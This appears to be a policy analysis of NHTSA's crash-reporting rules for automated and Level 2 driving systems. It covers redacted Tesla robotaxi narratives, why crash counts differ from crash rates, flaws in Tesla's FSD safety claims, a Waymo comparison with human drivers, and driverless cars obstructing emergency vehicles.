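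One weakness of the proposal is that "technical capability" is vague. Ford's cars could send data, but that data did not show that a crash had happened, so the new duty would have had little effect until Ford redesigned the programs. The NTSB (2026) made a more exact recommendation in April, that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to carry equipment that notifies the manufacturer of any crash the order covers. This would hold all carmakers to the same standard. But NTSB recommendations are not binding, the requirement would take years to write, and it would not reach the millions of Level 2 cars already on the road. The two proposals would work best together, with the broader duty covering existing cars that can transmit the right data.

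### Redacted narratives

Even a prompt report may tell the public little, because companies can still ask NHTSA to withhold the narrative and two other items. For most of a year, Tesla marked every narrative of its robotaxi crashes as confidential, the only ADS operator to do so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Tesla released all 17 narratives in May 2026.

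Electrek judged that Tesla's system was not at fault in most of the crashes, so the company's secrecy had partly worked against it. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, citing TechCrunch, reported that at least two of the crashes happened while a remote operator was driving the car. Both took place in Austin, with a safety monitor in the car and no passengers. Anyone who had counted Tesla's reports without the narratives would have blamed the driving software for crashes in which a human was steering.

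Even after the release, the order still lets Tesla claim confidentiality for future narratives. In a letter dated June 16 (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA why it let Tesla "redact all details" of its crashes. The letter was mainly about FSD, the Level 2 system, and the senators relied on a November 2025 post by Philip Koopman for Tesla's redactions. It is therefore poor evidence of Tesla's practice after May, at least for robotaxis.

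Consumer Reports argued that details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever" be confidential, though it accepted that some technical data might be a trade secret. NHTSA answered that federal law forbids it to release properly claimed business information and that it already limits such claims to the three items. It said it will keep reviewing the claims to see whether it can release more.

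The legal point is correct, but it does not explain why a confidentiality claim can stand for so long. NHTSA says on its web page about the order that once a company files a proper request, it keeps the information confidential until its chief counsel rules. A company can therefore keep a narrative hidden for as long as the ruling takes. Setting a deadline for these rulings would not require changing trade secret law. The other ADS operators published at least part of their narratives without apparent harm, so it is hard to argue that a whole narrative is a trade secret.

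Publishing a company's account also helps others check its accuracy. A witness, a police officer or an injured person can notice what the account leaves out, but not if it is redacted.

### Why crash counts are not crash rates

The number of crashes each company has reported does not show which cars are safest. These counts are not crash rates, because the order does not require companies to report how many cars they run or how far they drive. Companies also detect different shares of their crashes, and an ADS operator has to report minor crashes that the maker of a Level 2 car does not.

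Suppose three fleets are equally safe, each with two serious crashes per million miles. One belongs to a robotaxi operator that knows about all its crashes. The other two belong to makers of Level 2 cars, and only one maker's cars send automatic crash alerts.

| | Robotaxi operator | Carmaker with crash alerts | Carmaker without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 10 million | 100 million | 100 million |
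| Serious crashes | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Share the company learns of | 100% | 95% | 20% |
| Serious crashes reported | 20 | 190 | 40 |
| Minor crashes reported | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total reports | 80 | 190 | 40 |
| Reports per million miles | 8.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Serious crashes reported per million miles | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The carmaker with crash alerts looks worst by total reports. The robotaxi operator looks worst per mile, with a rate 20 times that of the carmaker without alerts. Counting only serious crashes brings the robotaxi operator and the carmaker with alerts close to their true rate of 2.0, but the carmaker without alerts still looks five times safer than it is. Mileage is necessary but not sufficient for a fair comparison.

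Even counting the crashes takes some care. NHTSA's opening record on Avride lists 18 report entries for 16 crashes because Avride updated one report twice. The files give each incident an identifier so that readers can match duplicates, but NHTSA warns that the identifier may be missing or wrong.

The lack of mileage in the federal data also means that nobody can use it to check companies' claims about their incident rates. After NHTSA opened its investigation, Avride said that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage, according to The Machine Record. That may be true, but the federal data can't confirm it, and California's new rules on reporting mileage didn't cover Avride's cars, which were in Texas.

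Tesla's claims for FSD have had far more influence. The senators' letter, which draws on a Reuters investigation, describes a finance chief who called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and a chart from Elon Musk showing 85% fewer crashes. It lists several faults in the method:

- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an air bag deployed, but compared them with national crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category.
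- It compared its cars with the average American car, which is older and has fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash only if FSD had been on within the last five seconds, while NHTSA uses 30.
- It relied on data sent by the cars, which can be lost when a severe crash destroys the equipment that sends it.

All four would make FSD look safer than it is. The first is the clearest, because federal figures for crashes with air bag deployments were available. The senators asked NHTSA to require disclosure of mileage, fleet size, road type and the method behind any public safety claim.

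NHTSA had declined to collect mileage three weeks earlier, in its reply to public comments. It described the order as an early-warning tool that was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and said it could ask for mileage during an investigation. The Avride case partly supports this position, because NHTSA could see without a crash rate that the cars were changing lanes into other vehicles, and a rate would not have explained why they did so.

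NHTSA's other reason for not collecting mileage, the added burden, is weak for robotaxis. Their operators own the cars and know their mileage, California now collects it, and NHTSA required Cruise to report it by zip code. The burden would be real for carmakers whose Level 2 cars send back little data, but NHTSA could sensibly ask only ADS operators for mileage. The NTSB had recommended since 2017 that manufacturers report miles driven with automation on. In April 2026 it closed that recommendation as "unacceptable action", and it did not ask for mileage in any of its new recommendations to NHTSA.

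### Waymo compared with human drivers

Researchers can calculate a crash rate from the federal reports if they know how many miles the cars drove. Waymo publishes its mileage on its website, and its researchers have used both sources to compare its cars with human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the best-known peer-reviewed comparison in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel through January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from its reports under the General Order, and human crash rates from data for the same kinds of vehicles and roads in the same places.

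Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, fewer that set off an air bag and fewer that caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes that injured someone were 96% less common (uncertainty range 87% to 99%) and crashes that set off an air bag were 91% less common. Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types studied.

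This comparison is much better than Tesla's because it compares similar outcomes on similar roads. An air bag deployment is also hard to miss or dispute. Differences this large would remain even with a fair amount of error in the human figures, which depend on police reports and on estimates of crashes not reported to police.

There are still good reasons for caution. Waymo employed the researchers, supplied the mileage and wrote the crash reports. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it does not show that the cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person. The study's data also end before Waymo opened freeway rides to ordinary passengers in November 2025 and much of its expansion to new cities.

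The data cannot show much about deaths either. Roughly 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, 56.7 million miles would produce about 0.7 deaths on average, with about an even chance of none. The senators cite a January 2026 Bloomberg article by David Zipper, "We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers". That is right about deaths, but there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars do better than the average driver on injuries on city streets. Analysis by an independent team with access to the mileage records would make that evidence stronger.

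An omission like Cruise's would barely affect such a study, because the October 2023 crash would have counted as one injury crash whether or not the report mentioned the dragging. Statistics become less accurate when companies miss crashes or misjudge how serious they were. Investigators need complete narratives, so a data set can be good enough for statistics but poor for investigations.

### What a crash report misses

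Some of the worst behavior of driverless cars never appears in either kind of analysis because it causes no collision. On July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police, firefighters and ambulance crews over the previous several months. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke, cones and flashing lights. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that emergency scenes are not rare cases and that failing to handle them is a "functional insufficiency". He demanded that companies concentrate on fixing the problem at once and said NHTSA would meet with them by the end of the month.

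The letter named no companies or incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). As an example, the article cites local news reports that a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building in late May. The operator of a car that blocks emergency vehicles does not have to report it to NHTSA unless the car touches something or contributes to a crash.

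Six weeks before the letter, NHTSA had refused to require reports of near misses. The order says that NHTSA will consider non-crash incidents and may open investigations because of them, but the agency has to learn about them from other sources. San Francisco's firefighters had written 55 reports of interference by August 2023, almost three years before NHTSA described the trend as recent.

A general duty to report near misses would be hard to define, and NHTSA was probably right to reject it. Blocking an emergency vehicle and driving past a stopped school bus are much easier to define. California already requires companies to say whether a stalled car obstructed an emergency vehicle. If NHTSA required companies to report a short list of serious incidents that don't involve a crash, it would get the same information from the other states, with little extra work for companies that already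 review such incidents.

NHTSA is working on standards for how the cars must behave, which would set a level of performance for an ADS for the first time. Morrison told Bloomberg that the agency would first ask for comments on which "behavioral competencies" to require and how to test them (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). He hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.
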